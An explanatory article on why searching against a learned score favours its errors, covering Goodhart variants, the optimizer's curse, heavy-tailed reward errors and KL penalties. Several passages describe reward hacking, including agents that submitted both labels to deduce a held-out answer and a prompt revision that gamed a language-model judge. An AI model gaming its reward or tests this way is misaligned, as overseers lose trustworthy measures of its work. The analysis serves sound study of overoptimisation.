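# Optimising against a learned score: how search exploits its errors, and why final validation does not repair it

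## The search, the learned score and the ways a score can be wrong

Optimising against a learned score means searching for the answer, design, program or policy that scores highest on a trained model, which stands in for what people want. Developers use this method to train language models to write better answers, and chemists and engineers use it to choose among millions of possible molecules and designs. Running the model costs far less than measuring what it stands in for. But every such model is wrong somewhere, and searching for high scores also favours candidates whose scores are too high. Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, reward hacking or overoptimisation.

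### The parts of a search

Suppose a basketball club has to sign one player from 400 applicants, the candidates. The club cares about a player's contribution over the coming season, the true value V, which nobody can measure in advance. So the club's statistician uses the records of past players to fit a formula that predicts contribution from height. The formula's prediction for each applicant is the learned score S. Sorting the applicants by S is the search, and the applicant at the top is the champion. Before signing anyone, the club runs a month's trial with the team. The trial is the validator, a test separate from the score, and the club's budget covers five trials. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, also uses drafting by height alone as an example.

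The AI version, called best-of-n sampling, is similar. A language model drafts n answers to one question. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose, scores each draft, and the system shows the user the draft with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of n up to 60,000. In this version, V is how good the answer actually is for the person who asked, a validator might be an expert who reads the highest-scoring answer, and the budget covers the expert's hours and the computing time for the drafts.

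In symbols, a search over a pool C returns the champion

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in C} S(x),$$

and Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, measure what it costs to trust S by the regret, $\max_{x \in C} V(x) - V(\hat{x})$: the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the one the search picked. Nobody running the search can see this number. It would take a true evaluation (an experiment, a full simulation, an expert judgement) of every candidate.

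Some true evaluations take too long to run on every candidate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe *Janus*, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, and report how long some evaluations take. Checking a new method for multiplying small matrices takes about 0.7 milliseconds, so a search with a check that fast doesn't need a learned score. Getting even an early reading on the lifetime of a fast-charged battery cell takes about four days, and simulating congestion in a large data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours. A language model can propose thousands of designs in that time, and most will never get a true evaluation, so the search needs a faster way to sort them.

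Engineers usually call S a surrogate, and AI researchers call it a proxy or a reward model. Both groups often call the source of true evaluations an oracle.

### How a score is learned

The simplest way to learn a score is from measurements. Someone measures V for a few dozen or a few thousand candidates, chooses a family of functions (straight lines, random forests, neural networks), and adjusts the parameters until the predictions are as close as possible to the measurements. When there are few measurements, predictions where data are missing depend heavily on the chosen family, which may be right or wrong there. Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same 12 network simulations and had them predict how many computers can send data to one receiver at once before the network starts to drop packets. On eight unseen network settings, the best conventional method was off by an average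 of 2.125 positions in the list of sender numbers tested. A formula written by a language model, which could draw on what textbooks say about network capacity, was off by 0.5.

People are bad at giving an essay 7.3 out of 10 and rather better at saying which of two essays they like more. So reward models for language usually learn from pairs. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks answer a over answer b:

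$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(a) - S(b))}}.$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts S to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The scores can therefore rank answers, but their absolute values have no meaning. For that reason, Gao and colleagues shift each of their reward models so that the starting language model's answers score zero on average.

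### Four kinds of search

The first kind chooses from a fixed pool. The candidates exist before anyone computes a score, and S only determines which one is chosen. The club's list works this way, and so does best-of-n once the drafts are written.

An evolutionary search also uses the score to choose which candidates to build on. It keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some of them, scores the copies, and uses high scorers as parents for the next round. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, and in *Janus*, which builds on it, a language model makes the alterations by rewriting code. If a candidate enters the population on an inflated score, its descendants start with whatever inflated it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats best-of-n and evolutionary loops as approximations to the same problem of finding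 the highest-scoring output a system can produce within its budget.

Gradient search needs a score that varies smoothly with the candidate. It computes how S would change if each feature of the candidate moved a little, takes a small step in the direction that raises S fastest, $x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla S(x)$, and repeats. The formula does not include V or keep x among candidates that a sensible generator would have proposed. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) studies gradient steps in planning, together with the cross-entropy method, which draws many action sequences at random, keeps the best-scoring ones and draws again near them. Its audit uses one learned model to rank the pool of candidates that a search produced with another. This is a useful precaution because a model's errors on candidates found using its own scores may differ from its errors on candidates in general.

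Reinforcement learning changes the generator. The system samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the generating model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable next time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective for language models:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[S(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

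The first term is the average score of the answers y that the model π produces. The second is a penalty, with strength β, on how far π is from the reference model π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A learned score can still be useful despite its errors. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) compares rewards from a learned score with rewards from the oracle on a hard task built around green fluorescent protein (GFP). With the learned score supplying rewards, the oracle evaluated the top N candidates in each round, and the results were used to retrain the score. The resulting proteins averaged 1.00 on the benchmark's scale. Using the oracle alone for rewards, limited to the same N calls per round, reduced the average to 0.41, while unlimited oracle calls gave 1.07. An easily computed, imperfect reward at every step therefore worked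 far better than a perfect one available only rarely, at least where true evaluations kept correcting the learned score.

### What counts as misspecification

A learned score can differ from true value at every single candidate and do no harm. If S = 2V + 3, every number is off, and the champion is still the best candidate in any pool. What matters is the order. Wang and colleagues accordingly define misspecification as a failure of the score to preserve the preference ordering that the true objective gives. Written out, there is a pair of candidates x and y with

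$$V(x) > V(y) \quad \text{but} \quad S(x) < S(y).$$

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to policies, the rules for how an agent behaves, and illustrates it with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the robot's score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it omits a third of what the owner wants, but a plan with a higher score is never truly worse than one with a lower score. If the score also omits the bedroom, it can rank a worse plan above a better one, since cleaning only the attic (score 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (score 0, true value 2).

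Ma and Zhao prove a version with a tolerance. A score's choices come within ε of the best on every possible pool if and only if the score never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. The following argument ignores ties. If S reverses such a pair, then on a pool of just those two candidates the search picks the worse one and loses more than ε. Conversely, if the champion of some pool falls more than ε short of the best candidate, then those two are such a reversed pair.

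Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions avoid every reversal only when one of them is constant, and a constant score is useless. So nearly every score of practical interest is misspecified to some degree. They call their definition conservative because it counts every reversal, including those that no actual search would encounter. The size of the reversals and whether the search encounters them matter more than whether any exist.

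Reversed pairs also have other causes, which need different remedies. Wang and colleagues give authoritative tone as an example of a trait that reliably wins human approval. Suppose a correct but hedged answer has V = 7 and S = 5, and a confident wrong one has V = 4 and S = 6. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same annotators will not correct that order. A held-out test labelled by the same people will not reveal the problem, because it has the same bias.

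Random error, by contrast, averages out over many training runs and shrinks with more labels. Suppose two answers have V = 7 and V = 6, and each score equals V plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The error comes from chance differences in which examples were included and how tired the annotators were. About 24% of training runs will put the two answers in the wrong order, but their average scores over many runs will put them in the right order. Taken literally, the definition of misspecification covers these chance reversals too, but it is better to keep the word for reversals that remain after averaging. Both kinds of error affect the search in the same way. Once training ends, the random error is fixed, so the network gives an answer the same wrong score every time, and an answer overrated by accident can become champion as easily as one overrated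 by bias.

A score can also be wrong outside its training data. Suppose every answer in the training set has between 50 and 300 words, and in that range each extra 100 words adds a point of quality. A straight-line fit gives S = 3 + (words / 100), which is exactly right for every labelled answer. Past 300 words, quality falls by a point per 100 words, so an 800-word answer gets S = 11 but has V = 1. A held-out test within the training range would show no error. Whether a score is misspecified depends on the set of candidates, and this one is exact on the short answers but badly misspecified on the larger set that a search can reach. Labelling some long answers and fitting a curve instead of a straight line would repair it. Liu and colleagues show the same problem with measurements of GFP. They trained a score on variants close to the natural protein, and as the search moved further away,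 the score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

A bug in scoring code can make a score wrong even when no training data is involved. For example, a script might grade programs by dividing the tests passed by the tests run. A program that passes nine tests out of ten then gets 0.9, while a program that passes the first test and quits gets 1/1, a perfect mark. A search will find this bug as readily as any other fault. A programmer can read the script, see the mistake and fix it by changing one line, but a neural network with millions of parameters has no such line to change.

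### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the idea into four mechanisms.

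In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If a learned score equals the true value plus a random error, the candidates with the highest scores tend to have both a high true value and a positive error. The top candidate is therefore, on average, worse than its score indicates. If the noise is well behaved, a higher score still goes with a higher expected true value, so the top candidate is still the right choice even though its score is inflated.

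In the extremal variant, the search pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The fitted model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Or the world itself may change regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The club's formula fails in roughly this way at extreme heights, since the tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the first two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The 800-word answer is an example of extremal Goodhart with a learned score.

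Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to change a measure and the goal does not change with it. A teacher who alters students' grades, for example, raises the grades without improving what the students have learned. In Gao and colleagues' example for reward models, informative answers happen to be long, so the model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces long but uninformative answers. They treat this as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the name for interventions, so on their account training a generator to pad its answers would plausibly qualify, but picking the longest of several finished drafts would not.

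The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual example, possibly a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A learned score faces this problem when whatever produces the candidates can learn how the scoring works and act on it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold once models became capable of them. In 2026 Akhbari cited an automated research system whose agents submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the two scores to work out the hidden answer.

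The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, criticises the "adversarial" category as too broad to be very useful and questions whether the original law had anything to do with the regressional kind. The second criticism has some force, because regressional Goodhart makes a result disappointing, whereas Goodhart was writing about a relationship that stops holding. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead classify cases by their consequences. Further optimisation is useless for the goal in their weak form and harmful to it in their strong form. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

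### Guiding the search and reporting its result

A score can be used to decide what the search tries next, which Ma and Zhao call proposal, and to state how good the result is, which they call certification. The two uses have different requirements. For example, S = 2V + 3 ranks candidates in the same order as the true value V, so it guides the search perfectly, but the values it gives are wrong. Similarly, a club that signs the player with the highest predicted score may have chosen the best applicant, even if the prediction was 20 points a game and the player averages 14.

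People easily slip from the first job to the second. According to Ma and Zhao, this happens, for example, when researchers publish surrogate scores as outcomes, stop a search because the surrogate's confidence is high, or feed its predictions back into the training data as if they were measurements. To show the stakes, they cite a campaign that screened millions of crystals by predicted stability. An automated laboratory working from those rankings announced dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts reviewed the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

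*Janus* uses learned scores only to decide which programs get a real evaluation, and it counts a program as an improvement only after that evaluation confirms it. Benchmarks often cannot include this check. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) reports its protein results as the output of a neural network trained to predict fitness, and cautions that a high predicted fitness does not establish that a sequence would work in a laboratory. The same caveat applies to any comparison that judges its final results by a learned score.

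### Three claims about such searches

The first claim is that a search exploits the errors in its score. It ends on overrated candidates far more often than their share of the pool would suggest, and this happens more often the harder it searches. This claim depends on how large the largest errors are and whether the search can reach them.

The second claim, which is more surprising, is that a trustworthy final test does not repair a poor score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, the budget allows 50 tests, and the 50 highest-scoring candidates are all bad. A perfect validator correctly rejects all 50, and the search ends with nothing. Testing 50 candidates drawn at random would have found at least one good one about 40% of the time. The validator prevents a false report of success, but it cannot find the 100 good candidates that the score ranked too low to be tested.

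The third claim concerns wasted resources. The 50 tests can't be recovered, nor can the computing time used to refine the failed candidates. In battery research, 50 tests at four days each come to 200 days of cell testing. How much of this is wasted depends on how the results are used. Training the score on the 50 failures improves its ranking for the next round, but if the validator is used only at the very end, the tests show only that those candidates failed.

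## Why average accuracy does not protect the top-ranked candidate

The basketball club sorts its 400 applicants by score and signs only one. Even if the formula's average error over all 400 is small, that is weak evidence about its error for the applicant at the top. This holds even though the club does not alter applicants to raise their scores, and so does not push them toward the formula's errors as a search that generates new candidates can.

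### A nearly perfect score can pick the worst candidate

The usual measure of a formula's accuracy is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (V(x) - S(x))^2}{\sum_x (V(x) - \bar V)^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average true value in the pool. A perfect score has an R² of 1. Predicting the average for everybody gives 0, and a score that does worse than that has a negative R².

In their August 2026 preprint, Ma and Zhao prove that a learned score's R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the candidate it ranks first is the worst in the pool. Five candidates are enough to show how this happens.

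| Candidate | True value V | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 11 |

The score is exactly right about four candidates but overrates E, so E becomes champion. The club gets 0 when it could have had 10, the largest loss this pool allows. Because the pool is so small, the problem shows up in R². The squared error is 121 and the squared spread of the true values around their average is 120, so R² is about −0.01.

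If we add 395 applicants whom the formula scores perfectly, so that 200 applicants are worth 10 and 200 are worth 0, the squared error is still 121. But the spread grows to 10,000, so R² rises to 0.988. With 4,000 applicants split the same way, it would be 0.999. The formula still ranks E first, so the club still gets an applicant worth 0.

A search can also pick the best candidate when the score has poor average accuracy. If two candidates worth 0 and 1 receive scores of 0 and 11, R² is −199, but the search still picks the better one.

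A low mean squared error also does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose one of the 400 applicants is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. One formula is off by 0.51 for every applicant. It gives the best applicant at least 9.49 and everyone else at most 0.51, so the club signs the right one. A second formula is exact for 399 applicants but gives 10.2 to one who is worth 0, so the club signs that applicant instead. Both formulas have a mean squared error of 0.26, but the regret is 0 with the first and 10 with the second. Ma and Zhao prove that such a pair of scores exists for every pool of more than four candidates.

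A short identity explains why averages miss this. Write $x^*$ for the truly best candidate and $\hat x$ for the champion. Then

$$V(x^*) - V(\hat x) = [V(x^*) - S(x^*)] + [S(x^*) - S(\hat x)] + [S(\hat x) - V(\hat x)].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the champion has the highest score. So the regret is at most the amount by which the score underrates the best candidate plus the amount by which it overrates the champion. This sum involves only two of the 400 errors. Making the other 398 tiny would lower the average error but not this sum.

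A limit on the largest error would protect the choice. If no score is off by more than half a point, the search can't rank a candidate above one whose true value is more than a point higher. By Ma and Zhao's result on order and tolerance, the top-ranked candidate is then within a point of the best in every pool. Accuracy helps a search only as far as it preserves the candidates' true order, and in any one pool the order near the top matters most, since swapping the applicants in 300th and 301st place doesn't affect the club's choice.

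### How well R² predicts real selections

Constructed examples prove that something can happen but don't show how often it does. To see how R² performs in practice, Ma and Zhao used three design tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. In two of them, the candidates are settings for standard machine-learning methods (gradient boosting and support-vector machines), and each true value comes from a real training run. The third is NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of 15,625 small neural-network designs with their measured accuracies.

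Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates of six types, including random forests and linear models. They trained half on a random sample of candidates and the other half only on candidates from the worse half of the pool, as happens when past designs were mediocre. Each surrogate then picked its top-ranked candidate from random pools of 100, and Ma and Zhao recorded the average regret. The table gives the rank correlation between R² and that regret, signed so that 1 would mean a higher R² always came with lower regret.

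| Task | Candidates | Random training sample | Trained on the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosting settings | 1,152 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector settings | 576 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Neural-network designs | 15,625 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The lowest figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.54, so on the neural-network task R² might be almost useless for deciding which surrogate to trust. On the gradient-boosting task it's a decent guide, but someone who has only the R² can't tell which situation they are in.

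We also can't tell from the share of overrated candidates whether the top-ranked one will be overrated. On the support-vector task, two linear models fitted the same way each overrated about a quarter of all candidates by more than the tolerance. In pools of 1,000, one model's top-ranked candidate was never overrated by that much, while the other's always was. Some surrogates became less likely to choose an overrated candidate as the pools grew. On the gradient-boosting task, nearest-neighbour models overrated about a third of the candidates, but almost none of their top-ranked candidates in pools of 1,000. This may be partly because these models average measured values, so they can't predict a value above the highest measurement.

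This is one preprint about fairly small tasks, and none of the surrogates is a reward model for language. Still, it shows that a high R² is not a general guarantee, since it wasn't one in some of the cases tested.

### The optimizer's curse

Regressional Goodhart is a milder problem than the single large error discussed so far, and it appears even when no error is unusually large. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the candidate with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if many repeated estimates of the same candidate would average out to its true value.

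The proof takes one line, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a version of it:

$$S(\hat x) - V(\hat x) \;\ge\; S(x^*) - V(x^*).$$

This holds because the champion's score is at least as high as that of the best candidate, $x^*$, and its true value is no higher than that of $x^*$. The errors do not affect which candidate is $x^*$, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the champion's overstatement, therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the search is certain to pick a best candidate. Unlike $x^*$, the champion depends partly on the errors.

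In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 if there are ten such options. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the overstatement averages 0.54. If they are −3, 0 and 3, those figures are 98% and 0.07. The 2006 article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure after learning of a mistake in their simulation. The overstatement therefore shrinks considerably more slowly as the differences grow than the original figure implied.

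Errors that all candidates share do not distort the comparison. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will then pick an overestimated option. If the two errors are always the same, that chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is not biased on average.

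How fast does the overstatement grow with the size of the pool? For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding some level t falls roughly like $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. Among N candidates, about $N e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ will have an error above t. The largest error sits near the level where that number drops to one, and solving for t gives

$$t \approx \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

Ma and Zhao prove a general version. If the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than under a normal distribution, the top-ranked candidate's score is overstated by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ in expectation, even when the errors depend on one another. They also show that the overstatement grows at this rate when the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. This growth is slow, since going from 100 candidates to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\ln N}$ by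 only about 1.7.

### Noise alone does not make search harmful

Candidates in a real pool differ in quality, so a larger pool also contains better candidates. Let the true value V and the error Z be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let S = V + Z. V and Z play identical roles in this sum, so anyone who sees only the total should expect each of them to have supplied half:

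$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2} S.$$

The score is still unbiased in Smith and Winkler's sense, because candidates with a true value of 2 have an average score of 2. But candidates with a score of 2 have an average true value of only 1, because more of them have ordinary quality and a lucky error than high quality and an unlucky one. The search selects candidates by score, so the second average is the relevant one.

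| Pool size | Champion's expected score | Champion's expected true value | Expected true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The champion's score is twice what the candidate is worth at every pool size, so publishing that score overstates the candidate's worth, and by more in larger pools. The regret also grows, from 0.45 with ten candidates to 1.42 with a million. But the champion's true worth, shown in the third column, keeps rising too. A search through a million candidates returns a much better one than a search through ten, and searching further never makes the result worse.

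The R² of this score is zero because its mean squared error and the variance of the true values are both 1. By that measure, the score is no better than predicting the average for every candidate. Yet in a pool of a million, the top-scoring candidate's true value is more than three standard deviations above average. If scores had only random error of this kind, people could simply search more candidates and discount the top score.

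### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors do less harm because very large ones practically never occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Financial returns are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

In the normal model, the likelihood of a candidate having true value $v$ and error $z$ is proportional to $e^{-(v^2+z^2)/2}$. For a score $v+z$ of 20, the most likely combination is $v=10$ and $z=10$. An ordinary candidate ($v=0$) with an error of 20 is less likely by a factor of $e^{100}$, so a very high score is good evidence of a very high true value.

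Now keep the same true values and change only the error, giving it the density

$$f(z) = \frac{2}{\pi (1+z^2)^2}.$$

This error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the mean squared error and R² are the same as before. But its tail is much heavier, with the chance of an error above $t$ falling like $1/t^3$. An ordinary candidate with an error of 20 is now more than $10^{20}$ times as likely as a candidate with a true value of 10 and an error of 10.

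| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the two kinds of error are equally harmless. Above 3, their effects differ completely, and with heavy-tailed error a higher score soon indicates a worse candidate. In a pool of a million with heavy-tailed error, the top-ranked candidate's score averages about 81, but its true value averages about 0.06. A candidate picked at random would average 0, so evaluating S for all million candidates improves very little on random choice.

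The general argument looks at all candidates whose score passes a threshold t. Their average true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S \ge t] = \frac{\int v\, f_V(v)\, P(Z \ge t - v)\, dv}{\int f_V(v)\, P(Z \ge t - v)\, dv},$$

where $f_V$ is the density of V. This is an ordinary average of true values, except that each value v has a weight: the chance that the error makes up the rest of the distance to t. Suppose t is 100. A candidate worth 2 needs an error of 98, and a candidate worth 0 needs an error of 100. With a $1/t^3$ tail, the first is only about 6% more likely than the second, so the threshold hardly favours the better candidate. With a normal tail, it's more likely by a factor of roughly $e^{198}$.

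As t grows, the weights in the heavy-tailed case become equal for all ordinary values of v, and the expression tends to $\mathbb{E}[V]$, the average of the whole pool. Kwa and colleagues prove this for independent V and Z, provided that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than Z. Otherwise, exceptional candidates would be common enough to compete with exceptional errors. By contrast, they prove that the expected true value rises without limit as t grows if the error is independent, its tail falls faster than every exponential, and true value has no upper limit.

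That second result depends heavily on independence. In one of their examples, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exact for candidates outside the range from −1 to 1 and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for those inside it. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a middling candidate with a large error, because candidates truly worth 10 are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value as 0, but it is actually 1, the top of the noisy range. Their point still holds, because searching harder can't raise the expected true value beyond that.

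### Why a penalty on distance need not help

Developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty in reinforcement learning to keep a language model close to its starting point, where they hope the reward model is reliable. The penalty can fail badly when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues' proof builds a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting policy. The only change is that it produces outputs with scores above t with probability c/t, for some constant c, and makes everything else slightly rarer to compensate. If the starting policy's average score is 0, these rare outputs raise the average by about c or more, since each scores at least t. The KL divergence is approximately

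$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c/t}{P(S>t)}\right),$$

where P(S > t) is how often the starting policy would have produced such an output anyway.

Suppose the score S exceeds t with probability $1/t^3$, and optimisation replaces a fraction c/t of outputs with outputs scoring above t. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, one output in a thousand changes, the average score rises by at least about 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. With t = 1,000,000, only one output in 100,000 changes, but the average score rises just as much and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Raising t further makes the KL penalty arbitrarily small without reducing the gain in score, and raising c makes the gain arbitrarily large. If true value has a light tail, its average hardly moves. This doesn't work if the score has a normal tail, because the log term in the divergence then grows like $t^2/2$, so the divergence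 grows with t.

A policy like this exists, but training won't necessarily find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow during training, which could still leave room for real improvement. Capping the reward would also rule out the extreme case, but it would cause problems where true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

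They also checked whether the scores of actual reward models look heavy-tailed, using two open models, the larger being the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores were close to normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model, but harder to classify on random strings of tokens. They then searched for text that Starling scored too highly. The best text they found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have added over 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The exploit in the proof raises the score with much less divergence.

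So heavy tails were not a visible problem in those two models, but the evidence is limited. Both models are small by today's standards, and any search can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Gao and colleagues also found that true value fell under heavy optimisation of their reward models, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value, so the features that inflate the score also make answers worse. They mention heavy-tailed errors in Gao and colleagues' models as another possibility.

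### Shrinking the score

If the top-ranked candidate's score is too high by a known factor, we can divide by that factor. In the normal model, halving every score gives the right number on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, shows why this works more generally. If we replace each score with the candidate's expected true value given all the scores, the new top candidate's expected true value equals its new score, so the average disappointment is zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Mudd (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a method of this kind gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives.

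Halving every score raises R² from 0 to 0.5 but doesn't change the ranking. The top-ranked candidate in the pool of a million is therefore the same as before, still 1.42 below the best one available.

Shrinkage can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidate A scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 2, and candidate B scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The right shrinkage factor is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the error standard deviation, which is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Their expected true values are 0.8 and 2.4, so B is the better choice even though A has the higher score. If the assumptions are right and each score's uncertainty is known, choosing by the corrected scores is at least as good on average as choosing by the raw ones.

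The correction also needs a distribution of true values to shrink towards, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get one. People who are unsure tend to assume a wide distribution, which makes them shrink too little. If the true standard deviation is 1 but the analyst assumes 3, the shrinkage factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the estimate for the top-ranked of a thousand candidates is 4.13 instead of 2.29.

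Correcting for noise normally leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores are equally noisy, but heavy-tailed errors can change it. In the heavy-tailed example, a score of 3 implies a true value of 1.5 and a score of 20 implies 0.2, so a correct adjustment would rank the candidate scoring 3 higher. Making this adjustment requires knowing the shape of the error's tail. A test on a few thousand candidates would probably include no errors above 20, because only about one candidate in 38,000 has one.

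Systematic errors are even harder to correct. In the earlier example, the correct but hedged answer scored 5 and the confident wrong one scored 6. Halving both scores still leaves the wrong answer ahead, 3 to 2.5. A correction that reversed the ranking would have to lower the scores of confident answers in particular. The scores alone do not show that this is needed, so someone would have to check how good such answers actually are.

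## How a search finds and exploits a score's errors

In evolutionary search, gradient search and reinforcement learning, the scores from one round determine which candidates exist in the next, whereas ranking the basketball club's 400 applicants doesn't change who is in the pool. These searches can move away from the candidates used to train the score, and they tend to move towards candidates that the score overrates.

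### From one overrated candidate to a whole population

In an earlier example, a learned score gives every answer 3 points plus 1 point per 100 words. This matches real quality exactly up to 300 words, but beyond that length real quality falls by 1 point per 100 words. Suppose an evolutionary search uses this score and starts with 200-word answers. In each round, it copies the highest-scoring answers, makes each copy up to 50 words longer or shorter at random, and keeps the highest-scoring copies.

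At first, the score and true value of the answers both rise from 5 to 6 as the answers grow to 300 words. Then one copy happens to have 350 words, with a score of 6.5 and a true value of 5.5. It has the highest score in the population, so the search keeps and copies it. Some of its copies have 400 words and a score of 7, so they replace it, although their true value is only 5. Ten rounds after passing 300 words, the answers have 800 words, a score of 11 and a true value of 1.

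The evolutionary search lost five points because each overrated answer became the starting point for a worse one. With the same score, a search through a fixed pool of answers of up to 350 words would have lost at most half a point.

A flaw can spread like this even if it starts very rare. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has it, and in every round candidates with the flaw leave twice as many copies as the others. After 14 rounds, more than half of the population has the flaw. Real improvements spread in the same way, and early in a search they may be most of what it finds. But real quality has a maximum, which is 6 in this example, while the score rises with length without limit.

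The program only changes lengths at random and compares numbers, so exploiting the flaw requires no understanding or intent. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the same is true of language models, where keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a system's outputs where its scorer makes mistakes. In Wahi's example, a deployed system automatically revised a prompt, and one revision made the outputs use the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

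### Fluorescent proteins far from the training data

Green fluorescent protein (GFP) is a jellyfish protein that biologists use as a glowing marker inside cells. It is a chain of 238 amino acids, and there are about 10 million ways to change just two of them. The best-known measurements, which Sarkisyan and colleagues published in 2016, cover 51,715 protein sequences made by random mutation, according to *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*. *Empirical validation of ProteinMPNN’s efficiency in enhancing protein fitness* reports that more than 75% of the mutants were dimmer than the natural protein.

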